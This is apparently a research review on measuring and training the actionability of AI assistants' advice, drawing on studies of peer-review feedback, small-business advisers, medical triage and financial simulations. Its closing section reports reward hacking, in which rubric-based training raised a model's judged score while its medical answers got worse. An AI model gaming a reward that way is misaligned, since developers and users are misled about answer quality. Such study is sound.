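This is a reason to be careful with ratings that users give straight after reading an answer. A warning that the landlord may keep the whole $1,200 could make the tenant feel determined, but the letter and the date would do more to get the claim started. The same point also weakens one objection to the chatbot trial, because if concreteness can change behaviour without first changing intentions, adjusting for intention may not have hidden much of its effect.

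The plan wasn't enough by itself, because people also needed some arousal to act at all, though the level of fear made no difference to how many got a shot. A clear route to the health centre doesn't help a student who sees no reason to go. The tenant already has a reason to act, and so did most people in the chatbot trial, who had picked a problem of their own to discuss.

The two studies also differ in how hard the advice was to follow. Getting a free shot takes one visit to a known place. Much of the advice in the chatbot trial was probably about sleep, exercise, work or a relationship, and people would have to keep following it for weeks. A plan may help someone start a habit but not be enough to maintain it.

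### If-then plans

Psychologists have since run hundreds of experiments on implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "When X happens, I will do Y." Unlike a goal, such as "I want my deposit back", an implementation intention specifies in advance when, where and how the person will act. In theory, the plan ties an action to a cue, so that when the cue appears, the person remembers the action and can begin without having to decide again.

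In Shiffman and colleagues' terms, the "when" part makes the plan decidable and the "I will" part makes it executable.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who planned when, where and how they would act did better at reaching their goals than people who didn't, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a normal curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of the people who didn't plan this way.

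By 2024 the evidence had grown to 642 tests. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thinking, feelings or behaviour, which puts the early estimate near the top of the range. At 0.27, the average planner would do better than only about 61% of people who didn't plan. Plans helped more when they had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan. In their review *Psychology of Planning*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025) also conclude that the benefit depends on the person, the goal and the plan.

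These experiments test whether people do better when they form a plan, not whether they are more likely to follow a detailed answer than a vague one. The results are still encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to give concrete advice.

### Receiving a plan and forming one

An assistant can supply all the parts of a plan without the user ever adopting it. The difference is easier to see with the tenant:

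| | Example |
|---|---|
| General advice | "You could write to your landlord." |
| A concrete step | "Send this letter today and keep a copy." |
| A plan the tenant receives | "If your landlord hasn't paid by 24 April, file a claim the next day." |
| A plan the tenant forms | "When I finish work tomorrow, I'll print the letter at the library and post it on the way home." |

The received plan already has an if-then form, and a rater would probably give it a high score. But the assistant chose its cue, 25 April, and the tenant may be travelling that day or may read the sentence and forget it. The tenant's own plan uses a cue that is certain to come up, and it deals with a small obstacle (no printer at home) that the assistant didn't know about. By writing it, the tenant has also decided to act and, in a sense, rehearsed the steps.

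If-then plans seem to help with goals that other people have assigned as well as goals that people chose for themselves. So even if the assistant suggested writing to the landlord, the tenant could still benefit from deciding when and where to do it.

Plans that people are given can also work on their own. In the tetanus experiment, the researchers gave students a plan, and more of them got the shot. It probably helped that all the students had to go to the same place for the same thing, so one plan could suit nearly everyone. An assistant that knows little about someone's week is less able to write a plan that suits them.

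An assistant could help close the gap by giving the tenant the letter and then asking, "When could you post this?" That question might help the tenant more than another paragraph of instructions, though neither the chatbot trial nor the tetanus experiment tested it. But it could lower the answer's score if the judge treats questions as vague, as GPT-4o often did with peer-review comments.

### Feedback to peer reviewers

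At a large AI conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested an AI system that read each review and suggested improvements to the reviewer. They could see what reviewers did with the suggestions without asking them. Although the system also pointed out unprofessional remarks and questions that the submitted paper already answered, most of its suggestions concerned vague comments. For example, if a reviewer wrote that a figure was very hard to understand, the system suggested explaining which parts were unclear.

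The researchers randomly assigned about half of 44,831 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference to get feedback. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback, and reviewers were free to ignore it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favors the system because it leaves out 3,521 reviews that were assigned to get feedback but never did, mostly because they were already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4% of all reviews assigned to feedback, still 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

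Reviewers took up about 18% of the system's 69,836 suggestions, according to a Claude model's comparison of the reviews before and after. Reviewers who revised at all took up about two-thirds of theirs. Those who received fewer suggestions tended to use a larger proportion of them. This may be a reason to give the tenant one letter to send rather than ten things to consider, although the researchers didn't vary the number of suggestions at random.

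Some of the feedback included wording that reviewers could copy. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered image classification but no other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Another reviewer got only general prompts to explain why an assumption was a problem, and wrote a long new passage that cited earlier research. Copying the questions was quick, but the second reviewer contributed something the system hadn't supplied. Two examples can't show which approach works more often. The trial compared feedback with no feedback, so it can't show how reviewers would have responded to vaguer suggestions.

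The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these from reviews by people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and earlier research cited in the paper found that people who judge reviews are easily swayed by length.

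The feedback was meant to make the reviews more useful to the papers' authors, who have to act on them. Authors wrote an average of 855 words in reply to reviewers assigned to receive feedback, compared with 807 words for the control group. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer and more actionable reviews may have let authors respond in more detail.

The revisions can't easily account for the whole 48-word increase in the average author reply. Reviewers revised only about a quarter of the reviews assigned to feedback, so each revised review would have had to draw about 200 extra words from the authors. But replies to revised reviews were only 56 words longer than replies to reviews that got feedback and weren't revised. This comparison is rough because reviewers weren't randomly assigned to revise. Some of the increase may have come from livelier discussion, since reviewers assigned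 to feedback also wrote slightly longer responses to the authors.

The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review assigned to receive feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearer criticism can help authors fix a paper, but it can also help a committee reject it, so acceptance is a poor measure of whether authors followed the advice. A better measure would be the share of requested changes that appeared in the final papers, which Thakkar and colleagues didn't report.

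## Does concrete advice leave people better off?

People who act on concrete advice don't always benefit from it. The advice may be wrong, or it may suit most people but not them. Few studies of AI advice follow users long enough to see whether the advice helped, but a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya did.

### An AI adviser for small businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of businesses ranging from food stalls to poultry farms. In 2023 they gave a randomly chosen half a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The other half got links to free training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and four in the months after.

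The researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer each question with three to five "actionable, easy-to-implement strategies", and to explain the benefits and steps of each. Owners could type a number to get more detail on a strategy. Every owner with the adviser got this version, so the experiment didn't vary actionability. It compared actionable AI advice with a guide that people ignored, so it can't show how vaguer AI advice would have done.

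On average, the adviser made no significant difference to revenue or profits. In the later surveys, monthly profits averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings with the adviser and 25,699 without it. But the adviser lowered business performance by nearly 10% for the half of owners who had been doing worse before the experiment, and may have raised it by more than 15% for the half who had been doing better.

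The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correction for multiple tests. Otis and colleagues planned this comparison in advance. They also planned comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and neither showed a clear difference.

### Similar advice, different choices

Owners in the two halves didn't differ much in what they asked or in the advice they received. Among those who used the adviser, the median owner in the weaker half sent nine messages and the median owner in the stronger half sent eight. The median number of suggestions received was 15 in both halves. In a 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

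Owners in the two halves said they had made different changes. Those in the stronger half often described changes specific to their business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, which the researchers wrote for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives another example, a car wash that started selling cold sodas to waiting customers. In the weaker half, owners with the adviser were more likely to report discounts and advertising. One listed discounts, packaging and painting the shop to advertise it.

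Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at picking out the suggestions that suited them, while weaker owners chose generic ones that cut their prices or raised their costs. Their word counts partly support this:

| | Mentioned discounts or advertising, without the adviser | With the adviser (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

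The 12-point rise in the weaker half is statistically significant, but the fall in the stronger half is not. The table also complicates the explanation, because strong owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than weak owners with it. These tactics therefore can't be bad for every business. They may fail only when an owner has thin margins or chooses the wrong offer, which counting words can't detect.

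Otis and colleagues have also changed their explanation of the cause. In a February 2024 draft, they reported that weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks, but later versions drop that account. The difference in performance comes from a randomised comparison, while both explanations come from exploring the text afterwards, so the newer explanation deserves less confidence than the difference itself.

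### What generic advice looked like

Otis and colleagues published two full conversations, one from each half. In the one from the weaker half, a milk seller had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The adviser's suggestions included bulk discounts, such as a free litre for anyone who bought ten, and occasional "buy one get one free" offers.

These suggestions are easy to carry out, but they could be ruinous for someone whose costs have just gone up. Suppose the seller pays 50 shillings a litre and charges 55. Ten litres earn a profit of 50 shillings, and the free litre costs 50, so the seller makes nothing on the sale. The real margin isn't given in the conversation, and the adviser didn't ask for it.

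The seller then asked what else to sell and acted on a suggestion about other dairy products. Reliable suppliers were hard to find, and customers didn't like the new products. When the seller wrote again to say yoghurt hadn't worked, the first suggestion in the reply was to make cheese.

In the conversation from the stronger half, the adviser first suggested a more distinctive menu to the owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that low-income customers might not pay for them, so the adviser proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. After a special meal brought in fair returns, the owner asked whether to replace the whole menu, and the adviser recommended adding one dish at a time. The owner also pointed out that feedback from passing travellers might not reflect what regular customers wanted.

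This owner got better advice partly by supplying the facts that the first answer had ignored. Two conversations aren't enough to show that stronger owners generally did this, and the milk seller reported problems too. But they do show how a rater could score both sets of suggestions high for actionability. The free litre offer, for example, is a specific action with exact instructions.

Whether the offer is sound depends on the seller's margin, so it is a question of correctness. A rater who sees only the question and the answer can't settle it, and a fact-checker would find nothing false. To score correctness in cases like this, raters need either more facts about the user or a rule for marking down answers that recommend a step without checking the fact it depends on.

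A general warning doesn't seem enough to protect users. The researchers told everyone given the adviser that it could be wrong and to think carefully about which suggestions to carry out, but the weaker half still lost money on average.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might ask for the margin. The owners also reported their own figures, which covered only a few months and so would not show a benefit that took a year to appear.

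### Medical advice that users couldn't use

In a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the person described should do. Unlike the business owners, these participants did not choose their own questions. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or whatever method they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

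| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reported that participants with a chatbot made no better decisions than those without one.

Users often described only some of the symptoms, so the models had less information than when they read the whole scenario. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. It was often listed with other possibilities, and users had no good way to choose between them. The Kenyan owners had similar difficulty choosing from their lists of suggestions.

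The second column is closer to actionability, since choosing a level of care means deciding what to do next. The gap there is smaller mainly because the models did poorly on their own. A user who followed the model's recommendation would still have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten.

Bean and colleagues varied participants' access to a model, but not how actionable its answers were. The participants also weren't ill, so the study measured their decisions about an imagined patient rather than their own health.

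### Do newer models close the gap?

The models in that study date from 2024. Researchers have since tested stronger ones on similar problems, using scripted or simulated patients instead of members of the public. These tests can show whether a model gets the information it needs, but not what a worried person would do with the reply.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) suggests that realistic messages don't necessarily make models less accurate. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. They were right 70.1% of the time when the messages read like a patient's own, and 63.6% when an exam-style prompt required them to choose a lettered answer without asking questions. Some of the failures in earlier tests may therefore have come from the tests' format.

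Other results are less encouraging. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians had up to 20 turns to question the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models about 27%. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and was right in a quarter of cases.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, looked at what models do before they have the facts. They wrote four cases in which a patient's first message sounds harmless. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening emergency.

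Three models from 2026 each handled the four cases. In nine of the twelve conversations, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, one model recommended toast, rice, bananas and applesauce. This advice is concrete and would be reasonable for ordinary food poisoning. A patient too sick to read to the end might have followed it and gone to bed.

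Hua and colleagues then gave the models a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct any dangerous plan, recommend a level of care, and write a summary the patient could read aloud to a clinician.

| What the model did | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before any answer from the patient | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
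| Corrected a dangerous plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary to read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The summary is a script, so the instruction varied one part of actionability. It also changed the order of the conversation, and nobody measured whether patients would get better care as a result. The models could miss the decisive fact with or without the instruction. Even when told to ask what mattered most, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

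A reply can also contain several clear steps and still leave the user unsure which one to take. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes only that they feel dizzy. The reply combines self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so the user can't easily tell what to do now. The person would need emergency help if they also had weakness on one side of the body, but food and rest might be enough if the dizziness followed a skipped meal and soon passed. A rubric that counts steps would score the long reply highly, although one well-chosen question might be more useful.

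One trial measured patients' health, but it gave AI help to clinicians instead of the public. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics used electronic records with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign of harm and no clear benefit. It didn't vary how actionable the model's suggestions were, and trained clinicians are much better able than patients to reject a bad one.

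### Following financial advice for a lifetime

Some advice takes decades to pay off, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated the results in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write messages to a chatbot about their finances, how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people following GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22, through pay rises, job losses and stock market changes.

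Each year, the program picked a message from a real person of similar age, income and employment, replaced the details with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the written reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The results determined the simulated person's finances for the following year.

Most people would do better following the advice than carrying on as they were, at least by the standards of economic theory. In every age group, more than 20% of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually all the simulated people had more than that by the age of 30. A third of respondents owned no shares. Nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds, and they held a smaller proportion in shares after about 45. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

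The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, income fell by about half and the advice implied a similar cut in spending, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economists' benchmark, people drew on those savings and their spending barely fell. GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. More than 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at most 4% of a person's assets, in line with a popular rule but below the benchmark for almost everyone.

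The model's savings targets were so high that they would suit only someone who cared more about spending next year than this year. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the targets may be high because people tend to save less than advisers recommend. If so, whether the advice is sound depends on how closely users follow it, and those who follow it most closely would save too much.

The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice, so it doesn't measure how many people would, as Choukhmane and colleagues state explicitly. It also assumes that people interpret the advice as the second model did, and their published example shows how much this can matter. GPT-5.2 advised a 26-year-old to invest 15–25% of gross pay and to put $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. The second model recorded $12,445 for shares, which is 20% of after-tax pay rather than gross pay. It also recorded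 $5,400 for bonds and similar savings, which is exactly twelve payments of $450, the middle of the range for fun, so it may have counted the fun money as savings. A human reader could make either mistake, and a single figure with a clear purpose would have prevented both.

One comparison in the study comes close to varying actionability, although the study wasn't designed to do so. The researchers wrote a detailed prompt that listed the person's finances and asked for exact amounts, and it led to steadier spending after a job loss and less reliance on round numbers. The request for amounts probably wasn't the reason, because the advice was much the same as before when the researchers asked for amounts directly but kept the respondents' own messages. The improvement seems to have come from the rest of the detailed prompt, which described the economic assumptions and asked for professional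 planning.

Few users write such prompts, and the quality of the question affected the result. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, people using AI for financial advice for the first time who followed the advice ended up with almost $100,000 less at age 60 than those who had used it before. As in Kenya, the same adviser helped some users more than others, but here the difference came from what they asked rather than which suggestions they chose.

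### Rules of thumb against full training

A trial without AI varied the form of advice more directly. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) worked with a bank in the Dominican Republic that lent to very small businesses. They randomly assigned about 1,200 of its customers to a standard accounting course, a course in simple financial rules, or no training.

Both courses dealt with problems such as keeping business and household money apart. The accounting course taught the principles and the record-keeping. The simpler course gave owners a routine they could start that evening. They were to keep the two sums in separate drawers and leave a note whenever they moved money between them.

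The rules of thumb improved the owners' financial practices, the quality of their reported figures and their revenues, while the accounting course had no significant effect. The simpler course also helped owners with weaker skills or poorer financial habits the most, which is the opposite of the pattern in Kenya.

The number and quality of the suggestions may explain the contrast. In the Dominican Republic, experts had chosen a few rules that would suit almost any small business, so owners only had to carry them out. In Kenya, the typical user received 15 suggestions of mixed quality and had to work out which ones suited their business. Concrete instructions can make up for a lack of skill in carrying out a step, but people still need judgement to decide whether to take it. This is an inference from two trials that differed in many other ways, including the country, the decade and whether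 there was a teacher.

The trial is some of the best evidence that actionable advice can improve results, but it didn't isolate actionability, because the simpler course was also easier to understand and remember. If the researchers had taught the accounting course with equally concrete exercises, they might have found that simplicity mattered more.

### Showing people their choices

For choices and tradeoffs, the evidence comes from trials of patient decision aids, the materials that IPDASi scores. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, updated its review of these aids in 2024. Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomised trials covering more than 107,000 people who were deciding, for example, whether to have an operation or a screening test.

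People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options than people who received usual care. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they regretted their decisions.

These trials of decision aids repeatedly varied whether people saw their choices and tradeoffs. But a decision aid also explains the condition, gives probabilities and helps people consider their priorities, so the benefit doesn't come from a list of pros and cons alone. The trials provide little evidence on whether steps or scripts help, since a patient who has chosen an operation usually leaves the arrangements to the clinic.

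The review's measure of benefit may suit advice better than profits or symptoms do. Two well-informed patients can reasonably choose different treatments, just as one tenant might reasonably choose mediation and another court. An evaluator who counted only the money recovered would mark choosing mediation as a failure if going to court usually recovered more.

### From a rubric score to a result

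None of these studies scored answers with an actionability rubric and then tested whether people who got higher-scoring answers fared better. PEMAT's developers came closest by showing that readers of high-scoring materials could more often say what to do, but they didn't follow those readers any further. The AI Security Institute trial varied whether the assistant was instructed to be actionable, and found no reliable difference in well-being.

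The trials of rules of thumb and decision aids therefore give direct evidence about parts of actionability for advice that experts had prepared and checked. Applying those results to a chatbot's answer to the tenant also assumes that the chatbot's steps are as sound as the experts' and that a rubric would identify the same features that helped in the trials.

Researchers could test the second assumption with conversations they already have. Otis and colleagues, for instance, could score the adviser's replies for actionability and compare the scores with the owners' later profits. The scores might hardly vary, because the adviser's instructions required steps in every reply. Scores for how well each suggestion fitted the business would probably vary more. If those scores also predicted profits better, that would be the first direct evidence of how much actionable advice helps people it doesn't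 suit.

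## How should a rubric score steps, scripts, choices and tradeoffs?

No existing instrument scores steps, scripts, choices and tradeoffs together, so an evaluator who wants to score all four has to combine parts of several. The six yes-or-no items below illustrate one way to do this, but they have not been validated.

| Item | The answer passes if it... | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First step | identifies something the user can do first, in enough detail to begin | PEMAT |
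| 2. Conditions | says when, or in what circumstances, to take that step | GLIA |
| 3. Wording | gives words the user can say or send as they stand | None |
| 4. Choices | describes at least two distinct courses of action | IPDASi |
| 5. Costs | says what the user gains and gives up with every course it describes | IPDASi |
| 6. Sign of success | says what should happen, and by when, if the step works | Argyris's conditions |

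Raters score these items as if every fact in the answer were true. Different people who know the relevant law or medicine score correctness.

Item 1 needs the most careful definition, since raters may disagree about whether a referral counts as an action. Here, a referral passes only if the answer specifies a particular service and what to ask for, so "You could speak to a tenants' organisation or a lawyer" fails. It also fails item 4, because two courses of action count as distinct only if they could lead to different results, and both of these are ways of getting advice.

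Before anyone reads an answer, the evaluator decides from the user's question alone which items apply, then uses those items to score every answer to that question. Item 3 doesn't apply if the user has nobody to speak or write to. Item 4 doesn't apply if only one course of action is reasonable, and item 6 doesn't apply if the step has no result the user could observe. This avoids a problem with PEMAT, where a chatbot that adds a table changes the number of items it is scored on.

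All six items apply to the tenant's question. The four versions of the deposit answer score as follows:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Actionability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and costs, 30 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/6 | Yes |
| Letter and costs, 14 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/6 | No |
| General, 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/6 | Yes |
| General, 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/6 | No |

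The letters pass item 2 because the tenant should send them today, and they pass item 6 because the landlord should have paid by 24 April. The false limit changes only the last column.

Most real answers will fall between these extremes, where the total can mislead. An answer with no step also fails items 2 and 6, so one omission loses three points. An answer that compares mediation with court but gives the tenant no starting point scores 2/6, the same as one that gives a dated step and nothing else. It is therefore better to report the six results separately and treat a failure on item 1 as serious whatever the total.

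### When a concrete step is the wrong answer

Passing more items isn't always better. In some situations the evaluator has to change what counts as a step, or leave some items out:

| Situation | What counts under item 1 | Items that don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| The advice depends on a missing fact | A question that asks for the fact also passes | 2–6, until the user replies |
| There is nothing to do yet | An instruction to wait also passes | 3, 4, 5 |
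| The user wants to be heard | Nothing | All |
| The decision depends on the user's values | A way of deciding also passes | 3, 6 |
| The user is trying to learn | Only a task that leaves the user the work | 3, 4, 5 |

Suppose the tenant had written on 10 April without saying when they moved out. An assistant that drafted the letter anyway might accuse a landlord who still had time to pay. Asking "What date did you move out?" is better, and it gets full marks because only item 1 applies. The letter would also pass item 1, since the tenant could send it, but it should fail on correctness because it recommends a step without the fact needed to justify it.

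The assistant could also cover both possibilities: "If you moved out by 10 March, the money is overdue and you can write today. If you moved out later, wait until 30 days have passed." This may be more useful than a question if the user is unlikely to reply. A vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" should fail, because the user can't tell which fact matters. Judges will need examples of specific and vague questions, because GPT-4o tends to score reviewers' questions as vague.

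If the tenant had asked on 20 March, the right advice would have been to wait until 31 March. Language models often report a problem when nothing is wrong. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACTREVIEW*, using a system that suggests revisions to scientific papers. They asked several models to look for a type of weakness that a paper didn't appear to have, and to answer "None" if they didn't find it. In 360 such cases, GPT-5.1 reported a weakness 69% of the time. The researchers' own model did so 22% of the time, and it still responded to 95% of the weaknesses that real reviewers had raised. A rubric that always required a change would reward the invented weaknesses. Learning Commons, which makes evaluation tools for educational software, deals with this by giving separate scores for whether feedback is right about the need to revise and whether it gives a usable next step.

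Some users don't want advice. A tenant might write, "My mother died last week and now this landlord has kept my deposit. I just need to tell someone." A dated letter with two legal routes would be a poor reply, even if it scored well on actionability. The evaluator should leave this conversation out of the actionability average, because scoring it zero would encourage developers to add steps to such replies. The exclusion should depend on what the user requested, not how upset they seem, since an upset person who asks what to do first still wants steps. When the message is ambiguous, the assistant can ask whether the person would like help with the deposit now, and the evaluator can treat that as a question about a missing fact.

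For other decisions, an adviser can't work out the answer from the facts. Suppose the landlord lives downstairs and has been the tenant's friend for years. "File the claim on 25 April" is more concrete than a comparison of mediation and court, but the choice depends on whether the tenant cares more about the money or the friendship. A good answer would explain what the tenant risks with each option and suggest a way to decide, such as asking which loss the tenant would regret more in a year. Items 4 and 5 matter most here. Item 6 doesn't apply, because recovering the money wouldn't show that going to court had been the right choice.

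### When the user should do the work

In tutoring, a ready-made answer counts against actionability, whereas elsewhere it usually counts in favor. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors teach students from different backgrounds equally well, and actionability is one of the qualities it scores. A tutor's message gets 1 if it leaves the student with a specific task that takes real thought, and 0 otherwise. "How much do the cold cuts cost?" gets 1 because the student has to work it out. A message that adds 140 and 240 for the student and then moves on gets 0, as do "Great job, keep it up!" and "Does that make sense?"

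The tenant's letter would fail by this standard because it leaves the tenant nothing to compose. The standards differ because the users have different aims. The tenant wants $1,200 back and may never need to write another such letter, while the student has to solve the next problem alone. Users can also make the same request with different aims. A trainee housing adviser who asks how to write a deposit letter may learn more from an outline and a prompt to try the first sentence. The evaluator therefore has to record the user's aim before scoring.

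Three education researchers tested the definition on 180 tutor messages. After four workshops to refine the wording, their scores for actionability reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 before any discussion, and the LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.79. Both results are good, but the researchers seem to have refined the rubric on the same 180 messages, so agreement on new conversations may be lower.

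It is also unclear how much the actionability score adds. The benchmark scores scaffolding (guiding the student through smaller questions) separately, and the agreement figures for the two criteria are identical. Zhao and colleagues kept the criteria separate because they varied independently in a pilot. Their example is a message in which the tutor asks a guiding question and then answers it, but that message fails both criteria under the final definitions.

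The judge wrongly passed one message of this kind on actionability. The tutor asked, "Can you recall why we call it supercritical?" and gave the reason in the next sentence. The human raters failed the message because the student had nothing left to do. The judge seems to have passed it because it contained a question, without checking whether any work remained.

### Using people's responses as a training signal

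Developers may want to use actionability scores to train a model as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This favours anything that raises the score, even if it doesn't help users.

Peer review offers evidence of actionability that doesn't depend on a rubric, because authors reply to their reviewers and often say what they have changed. *RbtAct* uses these replies to train a model that writes review comments. The researchers matched 75,542 comments on papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference with the authors' replies. GPT-5 sorted the replies into five categories, from the strongest response to the weakest:

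| Authors' reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Made a specific revision | 44% |
| Promised a specific revision | 10% |
| Made a vague promise | 3% |
| Defended the paper without changing it | 41% |
| Deflected the criticism | 2% |

The researchers first trained a small Llama model to imitate reviewers' comments. They then trained it on 21,822 pairs of comments to prefer the one in each pair that had drawn the stronger response. Both comments in a pair were about the same aspect of the same paper, such as its experiments.

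Human raters scored the model's comments on 50 papers. Preference training raised average actionability from 3.28 to 3.46 out of 5, a small but statistically significant gain. GPT-5-chat, a much larger model, scored 3.38, which was not significantly different, but raters found its comments significantly more helpful overall.

Authors' replies also depend on whether a comment is correct and how easy it is to act on. A reviewer might clearly request an experiment that is already in the appendix. The authors would defend the paper, and training would count the comment as less actionable even though its fault was being wrong. In 45% of the training pairs, the authors had made a revision in response to one comment and defended the paper against the other, so correctness could have affected many of the preferences. Ease also affects the replies. Authors made or promised specific revisions in response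 to 72% of comments about writing and presentation, but only 51% of comments about more substantial issues. Comparing comments on the same aspect of a paper reduces this bias, though one experiment can still be much easier to run than another.

That link with correctness does little to stop the model from giving bad advice, because authors sometimes make pointless changes to satisfy a reviewer. The training had no separate check on whether a suggestion was sound, and *RbtAct* acknowledges that the model can produce "precise yet infeasible suggestions".

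### Protecting correctness during training

Ma and colleagues use authors' replies as clues to how a problem could be fixed. They gave GPT-5.4 each criticism with the authors' reply and had it rewrite the criticism as a diagnosis and a suggestion, covering what to revise, where, how and with what expected result. They did not give the replies themselves to the model they trained. People checked 500 of the rewritten examples and found 85% acceptable. The most common fault was a suggestion that the reply didn't clearly support.

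After learning from these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with a rubric written for each case. An answer with certain faults, such as inventing content that wasn't in the paper or addressing the wrong weakness, received zero reward, however much useful detail it included. Other answers earned a weighted score for meeting the remaining requirements.

Two people then assessed suggestions for 100 cases without knowing which model had written them:

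| Model | Valid and actionable | Invalid, as a share of actionable suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, told to use the same format | 55% | 11% |
| Trained model, before reinforcement learning | 61% | 20% |
| Trained model, after reinforcement learning | 74% | 10% |

This is evidence that training can make advice more actionable without making it less correct. The final model and GPT-5.1 had nearly the same average validity score (1.71 and 1.70 out of 2), so the gain came from turning sound diagnoses into usable steps, not from better scientific judgement. The format alone didn't produce the gain, since GPT-5.1 didn't write more suggestions that were both valid and actionable when it had to use the same headings.

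Ma and colleagues didn't test the same rubric without the zero-reward rules, so we can't attribute all of the gain to them. Training with one fixed rubric for every case slightly lowered the actionability scores GPT-5.4 gave, from 65.2 to 64.1, while training with case-specific rubrics raised them to 77.6. GPT-5.4 also wrote the case-specific rubrics and supplied much of the reward, so its preferences may explain part of the gain, although human raters and a Claude model showed similar preferences in other comparisons. Still, a fixed set of six items like the one above might work for comparing assistants but fail as a training reward.

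On another 175 cases, the trained model also presented one possible revision as strictly necessary 17% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1. For the tenant, the equivalent would be "You must go to court" when mediation was available. The rate was 19% before reinforcement learning, so that wasn't the cause. The training examples are a more likely cause, because they showed the model how one group of authors had dealt with each problem. Examples with several acceptable solutions might help, and item 4 would at least detect the fault.

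### How models raise the score without helping

Studies that have not been peer reviewed have found clear cases of reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with a strong judge. They then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they compared the answers without it.

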